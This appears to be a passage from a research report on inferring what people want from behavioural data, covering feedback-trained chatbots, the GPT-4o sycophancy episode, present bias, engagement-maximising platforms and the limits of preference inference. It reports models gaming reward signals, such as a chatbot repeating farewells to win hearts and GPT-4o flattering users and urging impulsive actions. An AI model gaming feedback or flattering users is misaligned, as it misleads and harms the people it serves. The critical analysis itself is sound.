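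Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on one of these signals. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a network on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters against this heart predictor and two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. They varied the weight on hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

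| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts as intended, but from a low base. A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the researchers assigned users to versions but calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent, and one user can give many hearts. Under a stricter test, that gain might not remain statistically significant, though the 28% gain probably would.

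Training on hearts made the model say goodbye more often, as the "bye" column shows. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies that contain "bye" are about twice as likely to receive one. In one case the aggressive version repeated its farewell turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. The heart predictor also gave legitimate refusals low scores, since few people give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the data and relied on the safety reward model to compensate.

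Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline did. Some of the missing questions were surely filler, such as "anything else?" But a behaviour support agent has to find out whether Ana still wants to run, and training on hearts discourages asking.

The heart model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction is much weaker. Han and colleagues found that a user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Because only one message in a thousand gets a heart, this compares an ordinary user with someone who hearts every tenth reply. Staying active is also a doubtful measure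 of success for Ana, who might stop opening the app because running has become a habit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

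The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable replies. This account comes from the company that made the mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

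OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, although its written guidelines for the model discouraged it. The company released the version despite the testers' concerns because the evaluations and user results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

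The measurements weren't false, since users had approved of the replies they saw. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI writes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An angry person may welcome a reply that agrees with her and regret it a few days later, but her thumbs-up records only her first reaction. For the same reason, Ana is likely to press thumbs-up when the agent tells her that she has earned a rest.

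User feedback was still useful in this episode. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals over the weekend after the release, and feedback from users helped convince it to withdraw the update. Staff who were looking for a problem read several days of users' reactions and found what the count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had missed.

### Follow-up messages and edits

A heart or thumb rating carries very little information, whereas a user who writes "I asked for one word" explains what was wrong with the reply and how to fix it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on such messages without a reward model or any labels. Their method relies on language models usually writing a better reply after seeing the complaint.

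In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that she wanted only YES or NO. The method shows the model this objection together with the original question, and recalculates how probable each word of its reply would have been. The training signal for a word is

ln[P(word | question and objection) / P(word | question)]

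The word YES remains a good answer, so training keeps it. If the probability of the next word falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its signal is about −1.8, and training makes the model less likely to continue with that word. Afterwards the model should give the shorter answer without the complaint. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model teaches the ordinary one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used logs of real conversations with older OpenAI models. In one test they trained on 14,000 conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. In another they took 14,000 conversations at random. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

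| Benchmark | Before training | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of replies) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are real but small, and most of them depend on the filter, which keeps only about 3% of the original conversations. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval and lost a little on maths and coding. When the user's next message had nothing to do with the model's reply, the training signal stayed close to zero, so a change of subject does little harm. The paper also reports that a model adapted to an individual's taste within 50 exchanges, winning more than 85% of comparisons with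 its untrained version, but another language model played the user and judged the results. The researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model split each message into parts and compare every part with the original request. A factual correction applies to any good answer, so it should change the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is a refinement that suits only some occasions. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request for a poem or a demand that conflicts with the original task. If Ana originally asked for help with running every weekday, this rule would discard "forget about the running" as a conflict. That protects her goal if she is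 only having a bad evening, but it would also discard a real change of mind.

In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting preferences from passing ones by averaging. A single follow-up may just move the task forward or correct a mistake, so they measure how each conversation changes the model's internal state, average the changes for each user, and use the result to steer later replies. In tests where all 40 users and the judge were simulated, the best setting raised the Elo rating of an 8-billion-parameter model from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. But averaging removes only errors that vary from one conversation to the next. If Ana asks for an easier plan whenever she is tired, and the agent talks to her every evening after work, the average will reflect her tiredness as well as her preferences.

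Edits are more informative still, because they show what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected them from programmers at Tencent Cloud who used a code-suggestion tool. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats the code now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, and automatic checks remove noisy examples. After the suggestion model was trained on the resulting data, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

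This method suits coding well because programmers are responsible for code that has to work, which gives them a strong reason to correct a bad suggestion. Dong and colleagues go too far in calling the final code irrefutable ground truth, since a programmer who switches to another file may intend to come back and fix the first one. Edits are useful because the log keeps both the wrong line and the right one that replaced it, but when Ana spends an evening on the sofa, there is no record of the evening she would have preferred.

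### Polite users

People often thank an assistant that has failed them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that trained every night on the day's work, using a separate network to classify which attempts had succeeded from users' reactions. The first version of this network classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. The second version counted users politely giving up as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after their first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. With it, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, then slowly got worse.

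In another test, simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had carried out their request. Although the network interpreted their reactions correctly, 80% of the attempts it chose as lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. These were very small models with simulated users, so the percentages may not hold for commercial systems. But the problem doesn't depend on model size, because a reaction can't contain information that the user doesn't have. Ana reacts to advice within a minute, but neither she nor the agent will know for months whether it helped her become a runner.

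### How dominant are human preferences?

Chen and colleagues' claim that most alignment work relies on behavioural data is partly right for language models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, but also use other techniques and disclose little about the process. RLHF learns from people's choices, but these are mostly comparisons made on request. Records of ordinary use play a smaller part. In Meta's experiment, the annotators' reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and hearts added at most 0.3.

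Reward can now also come from sources other than human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes two of them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons in place of a person, at much lower cost. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, in which people write principles and a model uses them to judge pairs of replies. The judging model's bias and overconfidence then affect the training. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by testing whether code runs. Checks like this work for mathematics and programming, but no program can check whether five runs a week is the right plan for Ana.

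Written principles bring back part of the problem that Russell sees in hand-written objectives. But they handle unforeseen cases better than a points system does, because a model can interpret a sentence sensibly in a case its writer never imagined. For example, a principle about looking after the user's health would not need to list sprained ankles.

OpenAI combines these sources to train ChatGPT. According to its account of the GPT-4o episode, its reward signals are meant to capture whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec (its written guidelines for how models should behave). According to the shorter account, OpenAI starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply them. It doesn't publish how much weight each signal gets, so an outsider can't tell how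 much of ChatGPT's behaviour comes from each source.

A training run described as RLHF can also contain little new human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, has a stage called RLHF that uses the prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences, but not people's choices between replies. An existing reward model generates all the rewards. Human judgement can still influence this stage indirectly, through the data used to build that reward model, but other people made those judgements earlier, about other replies.

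It is therefore fair to call human preference judgements in the broad sense "dominant", at least up to the early 2020s. The word is doubtful for 2026, when these judgements are one source among several and developers reveal too little to rank the sources. Chen and colleagues need the narrow sense, meaning records like runs, skipped evenings and dismissed reminders. "Dominant" never described the role of such records in training language models well, though it fits recommender systems much better. An exercise coach built on a language model would inherit a different problem from its training, because most of the judgements that shaped its replies came from people who had never met Ana and didn't know what she was trying to change.

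## Why people do not do what they want themselves to do

Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they later do the intention–behaviour gap, and Ana's is not unusual. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports 0.42 across 465 studies. On these figures, intentions account for 18% to 28% of the differences in what people do. Some of that is because people often intend to do what they already do. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation falls to 0.22.

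Experiments can show what happens when someone's intention changes, which correlations can't. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experimental tests that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Strengthening people's intentions therefore does change their behaviour, but only by about half as much.

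The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Ana was one on 15 of 20 evenings. What would help her depends on why she stayed in. Common reasons include present bias, habit, forgetting, lack of opportunity and a goal that has changed.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now over all later ones. Economists usually describe it with a formula that adds one number to ordinary discounting:

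U = u₀ + b · (δ·u₁ + δ²·u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the present moment is, and u₁, u₂ and so on are how good or bad later periods are. The discount rate δ makes each further period count a little less. The factor b, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion, whether it is a day or a year away. A person with b = 1 has no present bias. (Economists write β for this factor, but this report already uses β for how reliably a person chooses.)

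Suppose that a run costs Ana 6.1 units of effort and discomfort now and brings her 10 units of benefit later. Let b be 0.5, and leave out ordinary discounting by setting δ to 1. The value of the same run then depends on when she judges it:

- Tonight: −6.1 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.1
- The day before: 0.5 × (10 − 6.1) = 1.95
- Without the bias: 10 − 6.1 = 3.9

The figure for tonight is the one the noisy-rational model inferred from Ana's 20 evenings, and it corresponds to running one evening in four. If she chose a day ahead, with the same amount of random error, she would choose to run about seven times in eight. So she plans to run on 17 or 18 of the 20 evenings and runs on 5, although her opinion of running never changes. This happens because b shrinks the effort and the benefit equally the day before, when both are in the future, but shrinks only the benefit once the evening comes.

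Her record doesn't prove that present bias is the cause. A person with no present bias who expects only 5 units of benefit from a run also values it at −1.1 tonight. But that person would value it at −1.1 the day before too, so would never plan to go. The two people differ in their plans, which a log of runs doesn't include.

If present bias is the cause, help that adds a benefit during the run works better than help that adds an equal benefit later. Convincing Ana that running will bring her 11 units later instead of 10 adds only 0.5 to its value tonight, but a benefit during the run counts in full. If a friend joins her and the company is worth 2 units at the time, tonight's value rises from −1.1 to 0.9, and she goes about seven times in ten.

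### Snacks and gym contracts

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested whether people reverse their plans in this way. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, either fruit or something like crisps or a chocolate bar. When they came back, they pretended to have no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again.

About half of the participants chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 83% chose one on the day. Of the 99 who had first chosen fruit, about 70 switched to something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had merely been choosing carelessly, we would expect more of them to switch to fruit. Taking a free chocolate bar is a small lapse compared with skipping runs for a month, but the experiment is useful because it recorded both what each person planned and what they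 did.

Read and van Leeuwen think that the reversals can't be explained by people failing to foresee, a week ahead, how hungry they would be. Some participants were as hungry when they chose in advance as they would be on the day, so they could predict their appetite from how they felt. They still chose unhealthy snacks more often when the snack was in front of them. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to give up after one last cigarette, asking their future selves to show restraint that they won't show now.

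In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay a flat monthly fee, pay for a year in advance, or buy a ten-visit pass, which cost $100 at the two more expensive clubs. The 866 members who started on an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of about $75 a month in the first six months and went 4.4 times a month. That is over $17 a visit, compared with $10 using the pass, and four in five of these members would have saved money with the pass.

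Present bias alone could make this sensible. A person who knows that she gives too much weight to tonight's effort and expense may want a flat fee, because then no visit costs her anything extra. But such a person would have a realistic idea of how often she goes, and the members apparently didn't. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health-club users in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month. They expected 9.5 visits on average, while the clubs' records showed an average of 4.17. The people surveyed were not the ones in the records, which weakens the comparison, though attendance in the clubs was similar across ages and sexes. When asked to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

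Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Forgetting could explain that delay, but not why people chose the expensive contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour the explanation that people are overconfident about either their future self-control or how efficiently they will fit exercise in. They concede that pressure from sales staff could also explain most of their findings.

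Gym contracts and attendance logs are both behavioural data, but they point to different conclusions. Someone who saw only the contracts would conclude that monthly members go to the gym at least twice a week, while the logs alone would suggest that they don't much care for it. Like Ana's request to her agent, a gym contract shows that a person wishes to exercise more than they do, but it is a poor guide to how much they will manage. An agent that used the contract to predict attendance would plan for 9 visits a month with someone who manages 4.

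### What each cause leaves behind

Ana's log would contain the same 15 blank evenings whatever the cause. A designer who wants to tell the causes apart also needs other records, such as her plans, calendar and reactions to reminders. One would expect to find the following patterns.

| Cause | On a skipped evening | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | She remembers the plan, has the time, and puts it off | She plans runs in advance and cancels close to the time, and almost never does the reverse |
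| Habit | She sits down on the sofa without considering a run | She does the same thing in the same place whatever she planned, but not when she is away from home |
| Forgetting | The plan doesn't cross her mind | She skips more on busy days and runs more when something reminds her |
| Lack of opportunity | She works late, or a storm keeps her in | Skipped runs coincide with late meetings, bad weather or an ill child |
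| A changed goal | She no longer wants to run | She stops making plans, including plans for next week |

People sometimes fail to do what they intend because they forget. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds before. When their attention was divided, 24% forgot. Forgetting also has a large effect on what an algorithm infers. The estimate of −1.1 assumes that Ana made 20 decisions. If she forgot about running on 10 of those evenings, she made only 10 decisions and ran after 5 of them, so the estimate is 0. If she forgot on 14 evenings, she ran on 5 of the remaining 6, and the estimate is +1.6. Evenings when she had no chance to run would be excluded for the same reason. These corrections require a record of when she had a choice, but not a theory of irrationality.

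Habit also weakens the link between intentions and behaviour, because a familiar place or time of day can set off the usual action before the person makes a decision. According to Sheeran and Webb, people's intentions predict their behaviour better as they gain experience with it, but worse once it starts to become automatic. Ana already sits on the sofa automatically, but she hasn't run often enough for her intention to run to be a good predictor of whether she will.

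The best sign that someone will carry out an intention is that it stays the same when researchers measure it again. Sheeran and Webb find that this stability matters more than how certain people say they are. An agent therefore can't detect a changed goal by asking only once, at sign-up. If Ana gives the same answer in week three as in week one, she probably still has the goal despite the blank evenings. If her answers change, either she never held the goal firmly or she is reconsidering it.

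A plan can also be too ambitious, which widens the gap even when motivation doesn't lapse. Students regularly underestimate how long coursework will take. But Sheeran and Webb also describe evidence that people put more effort into optimistic goals than realistic ones and do better as a result. Someone who aims for 20 runs and manages 5 has a wider gap than someone who aims for 4 and manages all 4, but has run more. An agent that tried only to close the gap could talk Ana into a smaller goal.

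When the records are consistent with several causes, an experiment can sometimes separate them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid people for a limited period to use social media less. People kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests habit. The researchers also let people limit their own future screen time, and this reduced use considerably. That suggests a self-control problem, because people who are content with their habits have little reason to restrict them. An exercise agent runs a similar small experiment when it sends reminders on some evenings and not others. If reminders raise the share of evenings on which Ana runs from 25% to 40%, forgetting was probably part of the problem, unless she runs because the reminders make her feel guilty.

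### When more engagement makes users worse off

These causes matter beyond individual users because companies design products around what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a social media platform run only to make its users happy could still harm them if it took their behaviour as the measure of what they want. The harm would not depend on the platform putting profit before its users' happiness, which is the usual complaint about social media. They compare the platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl.

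In their model, a user looks at items one after another. One part of her, "system 1", is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The other, "system 2", thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all, but it can end a session only when system 1 isn't hooked. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
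- W is what she could have got from spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls its moreishness.

A session therefore has a part that she wants, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part that she doesn't, lasting p/(1 − p). During the second part she gets nothing from the items and still loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

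Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she stays away. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the platform tries out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
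| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

Every test up to 0.8 looks like a success because her sessions get longer each time. At 0.8, they are three times as long as at the start but worth nothing to her. At the next step up she quits altogether, which must be hard to explain from the platform's data, since her engagement had risen until that day.

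Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the platform keeps p at 0 and instead makes its content interesting for longer, so that q rises to 5/6, sessions again last 6 items on average, but this time they are worth 12. Moreishness is not always bad either. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 2 units as p goes from 0 to 1, the user is best off with p at 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also put a limit on how much the user can lose when engagement is maximised.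 If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value lies within 0.1 of 3, and the best content leads to sessions of 2 items, the user loses at most about 0.6 units, out of roughly 4.

A reference library might meet these conditions, but a feed of short videos probably doesn't. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure p for any real platform, though it cites experiments in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. It recommends asking users, because even a small survey can show whether the changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. A platform can then decide how far to trust its much larger store of behavioural data.

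Ana's agent could have the same problem. Talking to a friendly coach about running is pleasant, and Ana can do it without running. If the designer measures the agent's success by minutes of conversation, improving that measure may lead her to run less often.

### Whose wish counts

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones and that system 1 interferes with them. In Ana's case, this would mean that she is right about Tuesday evening when she plans on Monday and wrong when she is on the sofa. The formula for present bias doesn't establish this, though many people would agree with it. The formula describes two judgements of the same run, 1.95 and −1.1, but gives no basis for deciding which has authority.

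The usual argument for siding with the planner is that the other choice involves a mistake. Beshears and colleagues rely on this argument when they distinguish revealed preferences from a person's actual interests. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for recommender systems, between revealed preferences and considered ones, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. People who disapprove of angry posts but still read them may lack any of these three.

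Correcting for missing information is fairly uncontroversial. If Ana stays in because her phone wrongly forecasts a storm, her choice is not evidence that she dislikes running. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) still judge what is good for people by their choices, but let an analyst set aside a choice when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Where the remaining choices agree, the analyst follows them. This approach is appealing because nobody can overrule Ana merely by disagreeing with her.

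But on a tired evening, Ana may understand how hard the run will be and how it will benefit her. Her choice to stay on the sofa then still counts as evidence, alongside her plan from the day before. The two conflict, and the approach can't resolve the conflict unless someone decides that caring more about the present is itself an error. For people who go through this every night and regret it every morning, that decision seems right by their own standards. It is less obviously right for someone who occasionally prefers a quiet evening and doesn't mind afterwards.

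Read and van Leeuwen suggest instead that when a decision has delayed consequences, the preferences that matter are those the person will have when the consequences arrive. This rule works well for snacks, because someone who orders while hungry should think of how she will feel when she eats, but it works badly for exercise. By next month, Ana will have the benefits of tonight's run and the effort will be over, so she will be glad she went even if the run was miserable. Under this rule, her later approval could justify almost any amount of suffering tonight.

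In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to correcting people's choices for error. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before the person acts. If this were true, removing the distortions would reveal what the person really wants. But psychology gives us no reason to believe in the inner agent. The processes that produce Ana's supposed errors also produce her other preferences, and without those processes she may have no complete set of preferences.

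The snack experiment gives this objection some support, because hunger also influenced people who chose in advance. For a snack to be eaten just after lunch, 26% of people who had just eaten picked something unhealthy, compared with 44% of those who were hungry when they chose. For a late-afternoon snack, the figures were 56% and 78%. Asking people in advance removes the temptation of a snack in front of them, but not the influence of how they feel when asked. If Ana's agent treats her plans as what she truly wants, it still has to decide whether to rely on the plans she makes on Sunday morning or those she makes on Wednesday after work.

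Infante and colleagues' objection is strong against a designer who claims to have calculated that a run is really worth 3.9 to Ana, because she has never made a choice based on that value. The objection is weaker against an agent that helps Ana because she asked. A person can decide which of her conflicting desires she wants to follow, and Ana did so when she installed the agent and told it what to do on evenings when she is tired. The agent can act on that request without a theory of her inner self.

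She must also be able to withdraw the request. If she says "forget about the running" at ten to six, an agent that drops the whole plan gives too much weight to a decision she made while tired, but one that ignores her treats her as someone who can't change her mind. A designer could let her skip tonight without argument and have any cancellation of the plan itself take effect from the following week. In the present-bias formula, a decision about next week discounts effort and benefit alike, so present bias alone would not lead her to cancel. If she cancels anyway, the more likely explanation is that the goal has changed or was never right for her. Because tiredness can also affect decisions about the future, the agent should ask her once more, on another day and at a different hour, before it concludes that she has given up running.

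## Whether an algorithm can correct for human error

The noisy-rational model put the value of a run at −1.1 for Ana because it can attribute a skipped evening only to her tastes or to random mistakes. The obvious fix is to add systematic biases to the behavioural model, so that an algorithm can work out what she would have done without them. This works when the designer knows which biases to include, but Ana's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which ones she has.

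### Putting the biases into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote an algorithm that allows for two kinds of human error. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k at 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so $100 today wins. Seen from a month away the order reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days as $3.23. (The factor b for present bias is a simpler way to describe the same kind of reversal.)

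Their test world is a small street map with two branches of a doughnut shop, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. Suppose a walker prefers the cafe on balance but finds doughnuts tempting at close range. If she is "naive", she doesn't foresee the temptation, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she is "sophisticated", she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

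The algorithm starts with a prior over the walker's preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and uses Bayes' theorem to find the combinations that best explain her route. From the naive walker's route, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than doughnuts, because otherwise she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. But her preference for the cafe can't be strong enough for her to resist the doughnuts.

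In another example, a walker eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the detour to the cafe on the other. The algorithm gives a probability of 59% that she prefers the cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and can only treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard for these inferences. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Without that background, 71 others more often suggested that she preferred one shop or didn't know what was open, and the algorithm also ranked these explanations above temptation. For the three trips, 54% of 50 people thought that she preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error, and the usual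 95% interval would run from 40% to 68%. The result therefore shows that many people don't just count visits, but not that most people would agree with the algorithm.

### Three explanations of Ana's record

A route contains many small choices, and a detour is hard to explain unless the walker is avoiding something. Ana's log has one entry per evening, a run or a blank. At least three quite different explanations fit it:

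| Explanation | Value of a run to her, leaving out any bias | Evenings when she could run | Share of all evenings with a run | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes running | −1.1 | 20 | 25% | Leaving her alone |
| She wants to run but has present bias (b = 0.5) | 3.9 | 20 | 25% | Making tonight's run easier or more pleasant |
| She badly wants to run but works late on 15 evenings | 5 | 5 | 25% | Finding another time of day |

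Under Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between explanations only when it is more probable under one than another. Ana's log is equally probable under all three explanations, so a designer who begins undecided between them will still be undecided after 20 evenings. The explanations are not identifiable from data of this kind, meaning that even an unlimited amount of it would not single out one of them.

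Adding present bias to the model therefore makes the right answer possible but doesn't identify it. Suppose a run takes Ana 6.1 units of effort. From her record, the designer can infer only that b times the later benefit is 5. The benefit could be 5 with no bias, 10 with b at 0.5, or 50 with b at 0.1. By her own long-run standard, she is better off running if b is below about 0.82 and worse off if it is above, so the designer needs another source for b.

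### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this problem. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases. It also assumes the algorithm already knows what she would do in every situation, so observing her further would add nothing.

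Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces her actual behaviour regardless of the reward function. An agent can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the most it could have lost.

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For Ana, some of the simplest explanations would be these:

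- She wants nothing in particular, and behaves this way anyway.
- On each evening she wants exactly what she does that evening.
- On each evening she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any complete explanation needs a program that reproduces her behaviour, and these explanations are short because their programs do little else. A believable explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include details like this.

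We can't even use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants something or its opposite. For any explanation of her behaviour, there is another in which all her wants are reversed and her planner pursues the reverse of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second program is hardly any longer than the first.

The results about the absurd explanations and the reversal hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that believable explanations are more complex is only a conjecture. The paper supports it by noting that past attempts to find a simple account of human rationality have failed, and that cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as rational. The conjecture seems plausible, but the reversal is a serious problem even if it is wrong. The paper also finds that counting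 a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

### What ordinary assumptions can rule out

Nobody would seriously believe that Ana picks the worst option every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They hope that a few of these would let an algorithm infer the rest.

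They give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, and want to flatter him by losing. These goals are opposites, but she takes the same action for either one, using different information to choose it. If she calls because she has calculated the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, whereas if she calls because Bob's confidence makes her think he will win, she probably wants to flatter him. They grant that in practice we could also watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but we would need many assumptions about people to interpret what she did.

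For Ana, it would be enough to assume that people usually pursue what they want with some success. This rules out all three absurd explanations and the reversal. But it leaves every row of the table standing, since disliking exercise, putting it off and working late are all perfectly normal. The theorem is decisive against an algorithm that makes no assumptions about people, but it is a weak argument for thinking that Ana's wants are unknowable. Once we accept ordinary assumptions, other kinds of evidence can separate the explanations that remain. (This includes what she says, if we assume that people usually mean it.)

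However, the designer must decide that Ana's present bias is an error before treating a run as worth 3.9 to her rather than −1.1. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and no record of her evenings could confirm it.

### Learning the biases from data

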